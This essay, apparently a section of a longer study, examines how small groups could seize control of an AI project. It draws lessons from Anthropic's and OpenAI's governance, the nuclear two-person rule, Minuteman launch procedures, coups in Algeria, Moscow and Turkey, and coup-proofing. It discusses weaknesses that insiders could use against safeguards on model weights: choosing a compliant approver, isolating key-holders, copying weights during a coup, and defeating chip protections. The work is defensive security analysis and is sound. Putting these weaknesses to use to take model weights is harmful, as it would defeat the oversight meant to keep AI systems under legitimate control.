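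To win a board vote in 2023, Altman would have had to change the mind of at least one of the four directors who opposed him. Anthropic's chief executive would start from a stronger position, because the other founders choose three of the directors. A vacancy can also remove the trust's majority. In early October 2026, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three trust directors and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive could break a tie.

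Anthropic's employees may also have a formal say. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that they would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a popular leader could overrule the trust by vote, whereas Altman's supporters got their way by threatening to leave. The employees' vote would protect the company mainly from founders whom the staff distrusted.

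A leader might not need any of these votes. The trust has no authority over daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so the trustees depend on the directors, who depend on the staff. If Anthropic's directors dismissed a chief executive and nine in ten employees threatened to leave, the directors would face much the same choice as OpenAI's did. They would have more money to hold out with, since Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. But about $70.7 billion of its commitments, most of them probably for computing, fall due within a year of September 2026, and even with the money it couldn't quickly replace hundreds of researchers.

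Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote. Microsoft had no general vote at OpenAI either. Its influence came from the computers it provided and its offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Google, which has a leading AI lab of its own, could make a similar offer to Anthropic's staff.

The people a leader would need could also change without outsiders knowing who replaced them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders may name successors in a confidential ranking. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

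### If other governments had lent a third of the staff

Suppose OpenAI had been a multinational project in 2023, with 257 of its 770 staff seconded from three foreign governments. The seconded staff would have held no shares in the company, and most could not have moved to Microsoft without giving up their careers at home. If none of them had signed the letter and nine in ten of the other 513 employees had, it would have had about 460 names, or 60 per cent of the staff.

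The directors' ability to hold out would have depended on the skills of the remaining staff. If the seconded staff included enough engineers to keep the models running and continue training, the board could have waited for people to calm down. If they were mostly policy advisers and junior researchers, the company would still have been close to collapse. Even with secondment, the 460 could have gone to Microsoft, used the technology it had licensed and rebuilt the project without any foreign officials. To prevent that, the member governments would have had to make sure that no outside company had both a copy of the weights and the computing power to run them.

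The directors could have shown the memo in confidence to three governments more easily than to 770 employees. A government that found it convincing could have told its seconded staff to stay at work and protected them from angry colleagues. But governments are slow, and the whole crisis lasted less than five days. The governments might also have preferred Altman. He had spent part of that spring touring the world and meeting heads of government, and ministers who wanted results from an expensive project might have been as keen as Microsoft to have him back. Three governments would then have decided for all 257 seconded staff, and a leader who is good at winning people over might find three ministers easier to persuade than hundreds of engineers.

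In an actual seizure, which posts seconded staff hold matters more than their share of the workforce. In the three-permission lab described earlier, a chief executive who has won over all three department heads doesn't need seconded staff in other jobs, even if they make up a third of the project. But if one of the heads is on secondment and only her own government can replace her, winning over everyone else is not enough.

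## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

Armed forces have for decades required more than one person's consent for certain dangerous steps. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and launching a missile takes at least two people acting together. The rule's record, including some failures, helps show when a second person is a real obstacle and when the two go along with each other.

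### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Surety*, calls the rule the most important part of procedural security. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present. Both must have passed a screening that includes a background investigation, a medical check and an interview, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, says the *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

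*Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (U.S. Air Force, 2013) sets out how the two-person rule works on a base. Units mark off "no-lone zones", and a violation occurs as soon as one person in a zone has a chance to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. Team members must immediately stop and report any wrong act. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot form one with someone inside. At allied bases, one member of the pair may be a foreign national if the host country screens its people to an equivalent standard. Mixed-nationality pairs are therefore an established practice, and for some weapons, two nations have also held the locks and keys.

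A separate Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's label for information about how someone might bypass a weapon's controls.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles, called Minuteman III, in underground silos. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, with two officers on duty in each centre.

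A launch order would start at a command centre, normally the war room in the Pentagon. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, staff there turn the president's decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. An alarm sounds in the launch centres, and each crew opens a locked safe to compare the codes with its own. The officers take out two keys, enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn the keys together.

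In older centres the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The officers now sit side by side. They must turn the launch switch and three others at the same time, which takes four hands, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*.

When a crew turns its keys, that counts as one vote to launch, and the missiles need two. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an Air Force code controller says in Jason Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The second vote can come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. According to Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security*, every other missile officer on duty in the area can also send an inhibit code to prevent a wrongful launch. But if the order is genuine, several centres together can override one that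 tries to block it.

### How many people an unauthorised launch would take

The four rogue officers in two crews could not launch missiles today, because they would lack the unlock code. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote that before 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force denied this to Congress. According to Blair, the command in charge of the missiles installed new panels in 1977 that required a code sent with the launch order, because it wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift and needed a safeguard while only the other was awake.

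The plot would therefore need at least five people, including one who could get the code. They would also have to stop the six officers in the squadron's other three centres from cancelling the launch. If they had to recruit all six, the smallest colluding group would be eleven.

The number of people needed could also be much lower. In October 2010 a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with its 50 missiles for 45 minutes. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, Blair explained that the missiles wait about half an hour after an illicit command so that other crews can cancel it. Nobody could have cancelled a command during the outage, and he thought one from a single rogue crew might have gone through. If he was right, two officers and someone with the code would have been enough, although the Air Force maintains that one crew can never launch alone.

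Plotters might not need to recruit any launch officers. The military, not the president, holds the codes that make an order valid, and Blair (2020) wrote in *Loose cannons* that launch officers like him would not know whether an order had really come from the president. A few people in a command centre who could send a correctly coded message might get the crews to launch in good faith. One night in 1973, Blair's own crew took out its keys and prepared to fire after a handful of senior officials ordered an alert while President Nixon slept.

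An AI lab can have the same weakness. An engineer who approves a colleague's request to copy model weights may see only a short written reason, so a plausible lie could be enough to get the request approved.

### The president needs nobody's agreement

All these precautions guard against people acting without the president's order. The president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of his generals or Congress, and neither can overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). This "sole authority" has been written policy since 1948. The president carries a card with a code that only proves who he is. The defence secretary has no formal part in confirming the order. The command centre could send the order within a minute of receiving it, and the first missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the crews received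 it.

The voting system that makes a rogue launch harder also makes refusal less effective. Knight-Boyle points out that six of a squadron's ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still fly, because two of the five crews are enough to launch them. If the refusals were spread out, with one officer refusing in each of four crews, only one crew could vote, but even then an aircraft could supply the second vote.

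Officers have a duty to disobey an illegal order. But launch crews underground don't know why the president has given an order, so judging whether it is legal falls to the senior officers at the command centre and the general who heads Strategic Command. Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked the president why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. He found it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

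Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Mark Milley, the country's top general, gave similar instructions around the time of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Officers were not obliged to follow either man's instructions over an order from the president.

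Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, explains that the system has lasted because a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack, and because an enemy might doubt the threat of retaliation if several people had to agree to it. Wellerstein is not reassured by the idea that officers would defy an "obviously insane" order, because bad judgment in a crisis rarely looks like insanity. The debate returned during the Iran war, when Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, called on other officials to stand in the president's way. So far the main safeguard has been presidents' own reluctance. Most were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war, according to CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*.

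An AI lab would have the same gap if every copy of the weights needed approval from two engineers who both had to obey the chief executive. The rule would protect the chief executive's control of the weights against an engineer acting alone, but the chief executive could still order both engineers to approve a copy.

### The arithmetic of a pair

Suppose that each member of a pair has a probability p of being willing to collude in something forbidden. If they decide independently, the probability that both are willing is p². If their decisions have a correlation r, it is

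p² + r·p(1−p).

The second term is the covariance of the two yes-or-no decisions, which measures how far they tend to go the same way. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for an independent pair. Once one person has decided to collude, the chance that the other will too is about 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

| Each person's chance of colluding (p) | Correlation (r) | Chance that both collude |
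|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that lowering the correlation can reduce the risk more than better screening does. At a correlation of 0.1, screening that halves each person's p only about halves the risk, while cutting the correlation to 0.01 instead reduces it by more than four-fifths.

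This is the case for pairing an American with, say, a Norwegian instead of another American from the same base. The pairing can help even if the Norwegian is less reliable. If her p were 0.03 and the correlation 0.01, the chance that both would collude would be about 0.0005, less than half the figure for two Americans with a correlation of 0.1. The benefit disappears if years of working together make the pair as close as any other colleagues, or if their governments want the same thing. The same arithmetic applies when the parties are governments.

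### Cheating at Malmstrom

Nobody can measure r for a nuclear conspiracy, but missile officers have broken lesser rules together. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on a monthly proficiency test. One officer had texted answers to 16 others, and 17 more admitted knowing about it. By the end of the month investigators had linked 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers to the scandal, either for cheating or for knowing and saying nothing. The Air Force learned of it only because investigators looking into drug use found the texts.

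The Air Force reported no similar cheating at its two other missile bases. If that is right, the scandal gives a rough estimate of the correlation. The three bases had about 500 launch officers, so 18 per cent of them were involved. If involvement were unrelated to where officers served, the chance that two officers from the same base were both involved would have been about 3 per cent. The actual figure was about 9 per cent, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.37.

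That figure is probably too high, because former officers said cheating was common at other bases too, and cheating on an exam is very different from taking part in a nuclear launch. Most of the officers could have passed honestly, but they believed their careers depended on perfect scores. Still, shared pressure of this kind raises r, and dozens of officers whose job was to watch one another kept quiet about the cheating.

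The same thing has happened inside launch centres. A crew member may sleep on duty only if the blast door is closed. Twice in 2013 a crew left it open while one of them slept, and each time the Air Force punished both officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. Blair wrote that crews had also slept on shift before 1977, which clearly broke the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it.

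### Whether more guards mean more security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure, because each new guard might help thieves. If each guard had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and thieves needed only one, a site with ten guards would have a 10 per cent chance of employing at least one who would help, and a site with 50 would have a 39 per cent chance. Sagan also thought that people take less care when they expect colleagues to catch mistakes, and that managers who feel well protected take bigger risks.

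An Air Force mistake in August 2007 illustrates his second point. A crew at Minot in North Dakota loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The computer scientist Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the failures. The storage handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew didn't look through the missiles' inspection windows, the control centre didn't check the serial numbers, and the navigator looked only at the wing without the live warheads. Five independent checks that each miss an error one time in ten should all miss it only one time in 100,000, but the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist of their own.

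A plot shared by insiders is worse than shared carelessness. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, killed her in October 1984, a few months after she sent the Indian army into the Sikhs' holiest temple. They shared a grievance, so the second guard was no check on the first. Matthew Bunn and Sagan discuss the case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014).

Sagan's worry about extra insiders applies to guards who can do harm alone, not to people whose consent is required. If p is 0.01, adding a third independent person with a veto cuts the chance of collusion from one in 10,000 to one in a million. An extra veto may have mattered in October 1962, when American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Anderson, three senior officers had to agree,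 and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

Other scholars have replied that carelessness isn't inevitable. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that overlapping checks worked well there. Crews trained constantly, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing without fear of punishment. Sagan did not oppose all redundancy. He mainly warned against counting guards without asking what each could do alone and what they have in common.

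### From launch keys to passwords

In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency. He was a contractor who had worked for the NSA as a system administrator, and administrators could often copy files without anyone else's approval. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that he would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not fully applied two-person access at its data centres and machine rooms.

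A second person can also help an insider without meaning to. The NSA told Congress that a civilian colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer and that Snowden captured it. Snowden denied stealing passwords.

A mathematical method called secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented separately in 1979, can make such a rule harder to ignore. Several people each hold a number, and only certain combinations of those numbers reveal a key. Even if a superior orders an engineer to skip the procedure, the computer can't work out the key without one of those combinations. Anderson's example is a weapon that any two cabinet ministers could unlock, or any three generals, or one minister and two generals. A simpler version gives two people numbers that add up to the key, and banks manage the keys of cash machines this way.

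AI labs have adopted the two-person idea for model weights. In 2023 Anthropic, citing vaults that take two people with two keys to open, proposed that nobody should have permanent access to the most important systems. Employees would have to give a colleague a reason for needing access, and would get access only for a limited time. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it required more than one person to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights.

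When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 controls. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which would give staff more time to notice someone copying the weights. But the security standard it was meeting did not cover attacks by governments with advanced capabilities or by sophisticated insiders who already had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, and these are the people a president or chief executive would use to seize an AI project.

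Approval by a colleague is also weaker than two keys in a launch centre if the plotter can choose the colleague. Suppose each of 20 possible approvers has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request, and those who refuse don't report it. A plotter who asks all of them has an 18 per cent chance of finding one who agrees. The lab could prevent this by having software pick the approver at random and report every refusal to the security team. It would also need to watch the engineers who maintain the approval software, since they may be able to give themselves access without asking anyone. The Sigma 14 rule suggests keeping these engineers off the list of approvers.

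A multinational project could require the approver to come from a different country than the requester. If only the approver's own government could replace her, this would also help with the problem of the lawful commander. A president who can give orders to two American engineers would still need the foreign approver or her government to agree.

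## Nuclear weapons during coups: Algeria in 1961, Moscow in 1991 and Incirlik in 2016

The two-person rule works only if both people know whose orders are lawful, and during a military coup they may not. Two commanders may each claim to be in charge, and the rebels may be officers whom the guards have served with for years. Military plotters have attempted coups near nuclear weapons at least three times. In Algeria in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991, everyone with access to the weapons belonged to one country's forces. In Turkey in 2016, American troops guarded American bombs on a base with a Turkish commander.

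### The device at Reggan

By the spring of 1961 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years, and President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. Four generals who wanted to keep Algeria French, led by Maurice Challe, took over Algiers on the night of 21 April. About 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French troops in Algeria supported them.

At Reggan, about 1,000 miles to the south, engineers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reconstructed these events in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). The engineers needed more time to prepare the plutonium device and had postponed the test to 1 May. On the morning of 22 April, soon after learning of the coup, de Gaulle brought it forward. Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the tests, and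 asked him to wait. The physicist Yves Rocard, one of the fathers of the French bomb, wrote that Challe told Thiry to "keep it for us, it will always be useful", and that Thiry answered, "Yes, yes, we'll see."

Thiry and Challe were both air force generals and knew each other well. Some witnesses say Thiry sided with the rebels at first and changed his mind a day later. Others think he was stalling Challe. He had the authority to postpone the test, and a forecast of bad winds for 24 April gave him a reason to do so while he waited to see who would win.

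The chain of command made Thiry's position harder. His test unit reported to Paris. Colonel Celerier, who ran the base, also reported to Paris on the tests, but he answered to the army's Sahara command on defence and public order. The head of that command, General Gustave Mentré, joined the rebels on 23 April and told all his units to obey Challe. Some of the troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the rebellion, and 424 soldiers had just arrived for an exercise planned around the explosion. Celerier distrusted the armoured units, so he kept them out in the desert sun for hours on the pretext of training.

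The civilian engineers urged Thiry to go ahead with the test because the heat was making their instruments unreliable and they feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris. Their director sent a heavily guarded decoy convoy to the firing tower, about 50 kilometres away, and an engineer drove the device's core there in a Citroën 2CV, though one witness says they chose the car for its soft suspension.

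At 3 a.m. on 25 April the base cut its communications with Algiers so that Paris could announce the test first. The device exploded at 6:05 in blowing sand, with a force of about one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 kilotons its designers expected. Pierre Billaud, the engineer responsible for the device, later said that Thiry should have postponed the test in normal circumstances. Nobody at Reggan knew that the four generals had given up about four hours before the explosion.

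### Why the French exploded it

The usual story is that the French exploded the device to keep it out of rebel hands. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces this story to a two-page article from 1968 by Donald Brennan, who relied largely on one unnamed participant. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, later talked to former French officials and concluded that it had never happened. He presumably had second thoughts, because RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) announced a book by him about the episode.

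Tertrais thinks that de Gaulle and Thiry had different motives. De Gaulle expected the coup to last no more than three days and wanted to show during that time that he was still in charge. Pierre Messmer, his defence minister, said de Gaulle meant to "give a lesson to the rebels", and two other aides gave similar accounts. If de Gaulle had been afraid of losing the nuclear device, he could have had it destroyed at once. Thiry had more reason to worry about its capture because he was surrounded by troops of doubtful loyalty. Tertrais believes this is partly why Thiry went ahead with the test in bad weather.

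Tertrais also concludes that the device was never in real danger, since the rebels made no attempt to take it by force. But if Thiry had postponed the test again and Celerier had obeyed Mentré, Challe would have had the device. The smallest group that would have had to collude was therefore three senior French officers, one of whom was leading the coup and another his old colleague. Celerier seems to have been loyal throughout, and he may have been the only real obstacle.

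The lower ranks were not much of a check. Close to 200 soldiers took part in the exercise on 25 April so that the army could study how they fared. Some waited in trenches near the explosion, and others drove tanks towards its centre. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire* (2022) describes this as a deliberate exposure to radiation. Soldiers who obeyed that order would probably also have handed over a crate if their colonel had told them to.

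Challe would still have needed engineers to detonate the device. Its final assembly was automatic and took place inside the firing tower, and it was not designed to be moved in one piece. Seizing it would have given him something to bargain with and perhaps led to alarming headlines in Paris.

### Gorbachev's briefcase

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea. Nine officers had travelled with him to look after a briefcase called the Cheget, which let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates their testimony. At 4:32 p.m. all their lines went dead. When the duty officer asked about it, a general in the plot told him that the lines would stay down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew. The head of the KGB's bodyguards told the duty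 officer it was none of his business. The next day the officers' superiors in Moscow ordered them home with the briefcase, and they went.

The defence minister and the chief of the general staff, who both supported the coup, had their own briefcases. Experts disagree about what they could have done with them. Nikolai Sokov, in his chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais, explains that the system passed the president's powers to them if he was out of contact for long enough. They could then have ordered a launch if the warning system reported an attack, but Sokov isn't sure that they could have done so without such a report. By his count, the seizure took only these two men and the chairman of the KGB. Someone certainly used the system to raise the alert level. An airman stationed near Khabarovsk said that ground staff loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft, for the first time he could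 remember, and that crews received envelopes with arming codes.

Tsypkin is less alarmed than Sokov. He writes that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's had disappeared, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed among themselves to block any orders from the plotters. If so, holding all three briefcases would not have been enough to use the weapons. But the air force commander opposed the coup openly and still could not stop the alert from reaching his own aircraft, which supports Sokov. In Moscow on 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

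Sokov and Tsypkin agree that the main weakness was the KGB's control of both the president's bodyguards and his telephones, which let it isolate him at any time. Boris Yeltsin soon removed both from KGB control.

An AI project could easily repeat the Soviet mistake. If the right to approve a copy of the weights passes to a deputy whenever the chief executive can't be reached, plotters have a reason to make her unreachable. They have the same reason to block contact with a member government if its right to approve passes to someone else when it doesn't answer within the hour. A request that gets no answer should therefore lapse.

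### Two keys for Thor

From 1959 to 1963 Britain had 60 American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles. Royal Air Force crews operated them, but a US law, the McMahon Act, required the warheads to stay under American control (Harrington Museum, *Thor in the United Kingdom*). The two governments therefore gave each missile two keys. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers took orders through separate chains of command, one from the Air Ministry in London and the other from the US Strategic Air Command (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*).

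Rebels from one country could therefore not have carried out a nuclear strike alone, because the British could only launch the missile and the Americans could only arm its warhead. The planners at first wanted a stronger barrier, with the warheads stored away from the missiles. But getting a missile ready would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than a day's warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the warheads were fitted to the missiles. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, had been warned that the "only real control" left to the Americans would be one of the firing keys.

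The two-key control over Thor missiles in Britain was imperfect. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott found no sign that anyone meant to use these methods, but they think British crews might have managed to arm the missiles in a crisis. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one, because only one American took part in the procedure. Britain had a better chance than the United States of getting round its ally's veto because it supplied nearly everyone at the launch sites.

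The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows how much the American key nonetheless mattered. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles, said later that he could get no answer from the Air Ministry or Strategic Air Command and had to act on his own initiative. In practice, he could have used his bombers' British weapons without anyone else's permission because they had no coded locks, but he needed Americans to turn their keys to launch the Thors.

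### The lone sentry and the coded lock

Elsewhere in Europe, American control of the weapons was weaker. In 1960, visitors from Washington found fully operational nuclear bombs on aircraft in Germany and Turkey, with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American standing by with a carbine. When they asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist and one of the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

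President Kennedy's staff were working on how to protect nuclear weapons in Europe "against unauthorized use" by 6 April 1961, two weeks before the Algiers coup, according to a memorandum in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. The National Security Archive quotes the two dangers that officials had in mind, "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

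The lock, called a permissive action link, sits inside the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Headquarters keeps the code and sends it only with permission to use the weapon. A technician who opens a weapon to change its power supply might learn the code, so the designers could not use the same code everywhere. One solution was to give each small batch of weapons a different code. The early codes had only four digits, so someone who tried a new combination every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours to try all 10,000. About half of the American weapons in Europe still had four-digit locks in the early 1980s. Later models shut down after a few wrong attempts.

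*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. The pilot in the sentry's story had the ability without the authority. A coded lock would have prevented him from using the bomb even if he had flown off with it.

Guards were a poor substitute. Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base in the mid-1970s, where demoralised soldiers told him about regular drinking and drug use. In 2010 anti-nuclear activists got inside the inner fence of a base in Belgium.

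### A coup around an American vault

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, refuelled the fighters that the rebels flew over Ankara. The base belongs to Turkey, but American forces also use it. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated at the time that the Americans kept about 50 B61 nuclear bombs in underground vaults there, though the United States doesn't confirm where it stores them.

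The coup had largely collapsed by the next morning. The Turkish authorities closed the airspace around Incirlik and cut its mains electricity, so the Americans had to use generators for nearly a week. Police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of helping the plotters. He had reportedly asked the Americans for asylum and been refused.

Nobody has reported any attempt to take the bombs. Van had the same sort of post as Celerier at Reggan, but he could not have handed over the bombs. His men would have had to fight their way past American guards and open the vaults, and they would then have needed a code that only the American chain of command could release. Winning over more Turkish officers would not have helped him get the code. Of the three coups, this one provides the best evidence for dividing control between countries, because a base commander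 apparently joined the plot and this made almost no difference to the weapons at his base.

The arrangement would have been less secure against Erdoğan himself. His government controlled the roads, the airspace and the electricity, and the Americans could not have held out indefinitely against the Turkish army. The locks would still have delayed him, perhaps by months. After the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, which could not launch them. Sokov reports in Sokolski and Tertrais that experts in the Strategic Rocket Forces thought Ukraine could gain operational control of them in nine months. Ukraine had a missile industry and an institute that specialised in control systems, so a country without these would presumably need longer.

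### What an AI project could copy

Luck played a large part in these outcomes, and an AI project should expect less of it. None of these protections had to withstand plotters who had planned to take the weapons. Challe and his fellow plotters thought of the device late, and the Turkish rebels seem not to have thought of the bombs at all. A nuclear weapon is of little use for governing your own country, but an AI system that could replace officials and soldiers would be very useful for that, so plotters would probably try to seize the data centre on the first night.

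The plotters would not need long either. The coups in Algiers and Moscow each lasted about three days, long enough to copy the two-terabyte model in the steel-mill comparison 16 times. A limit on outgoing data, like the one Anthropic introduced, would slow the copying. If the limit were ten megabits per second, a single copy would take more than 18 days. Soldiers inside the building could still carry off the storage drives, so the lab would also have to encrypt them.

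The ability to copy model weights helps the defenders in one respect. Thiry could keep the device from Challe only by detonating it, which ruined much of the experiment. A lab could delete the weights at a threatened site and restore them later from an encrypted copy in another country. A false alarm would then delay work by a few days, so staff would be more willing to act on a suspicion.

While Thiry hesitated, the device stayed intact and the rebels could still have seized it. An AI project could also plan for this kind of delay. Its computers could run the model for only a few hours at a time unless key-holders in several countries renewed their permission. If a site's commander hesitated or communications failed, the model would stop automatically.

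Encrypting the weights is the closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link, and in some ways it is better. Good encryption has far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all, so nine months with the drives would not be enough. But a bomb is locked almost all the time, while a model in regular use runs all day, and the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Some chips keep the decrypted data in a protected area, but researchers with physical access have broken several protections of this kind, and the state hosting the data centre can get as much physical access as it wants. It would therefore help to have engineers from several countries at the site, so that no single nation's staff could work on the locks unnoticed, as the British crews did with the Thor missiles.

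Foreign key-holders would also have to be more reliable than the Americans at the Thor bases. If there were a 1 per cent chance each month that someone tricked or pressured them into letting a usable copy out, the chance of this happening at least once in five years would be about 45 per cent. A British crew that got round the American key would have had one armed missile, and the Americans could have improved the lock on the others the next day. Plotters who got a usable copy of an AI model could go on using it whatever the key-holders did next.

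## Rival security forces as a defence against coups: evidence from 110 countries

Three coups are too few to show how often divided control works. Rulers who fear their own armies have tried something similar in dozens of countries. They set up a presidential guard, a militia or an armed police force outside the army's chain of command, so that officers who want to seize power have to deal with armed people they don't command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing, which means arranging armed forces so that they cannot easily overthrow the ruler. The argument for it resembles the argument for staffing an AI project from several governments, and researchers can test it against hundreds of coup attempts.

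### Second armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) tried to explain why coups later became so rare in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

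Quinlivan found the same five practices in all three countries. Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army beside the regular one. They ran several security agencies, which watched the army and one another and reported separately to the top. They also trained their regular officers well and found the money to pay for all this.

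Quinlivan thinks training the officers makes coups less likely. A skilled officer can work out how much force he would need to defeat the ruler's guard, and he concludes that he needs several more units. To recruit them, he has to approach more commanders, and each conversation gives the security agencies another chance to catch him.

The second army has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight any rebels who get there, though it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It should report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, and its main garrisons lie between the regular army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade to 28 during the war with Iran, so Saddam Hussein could no longer fill it with men from his home town. After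 the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, came close to overthrowing the regime despite poor planning and little political support. Iraq's security agencies multiplied after that. Syria already had several rival forces when Asad fell ill in late 1983. His brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, with four brigades, and seemed to want the presidency. Asad set the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and part of an armoured division against him. The two sides faced each other for about a month, until Asad met his brother and persuaded him to back down. Rifaat would have needed the commanders of those three units to join him or stand aside, so a coup required the cooperation of about four people, compared with close to one in Iraq in 1973.

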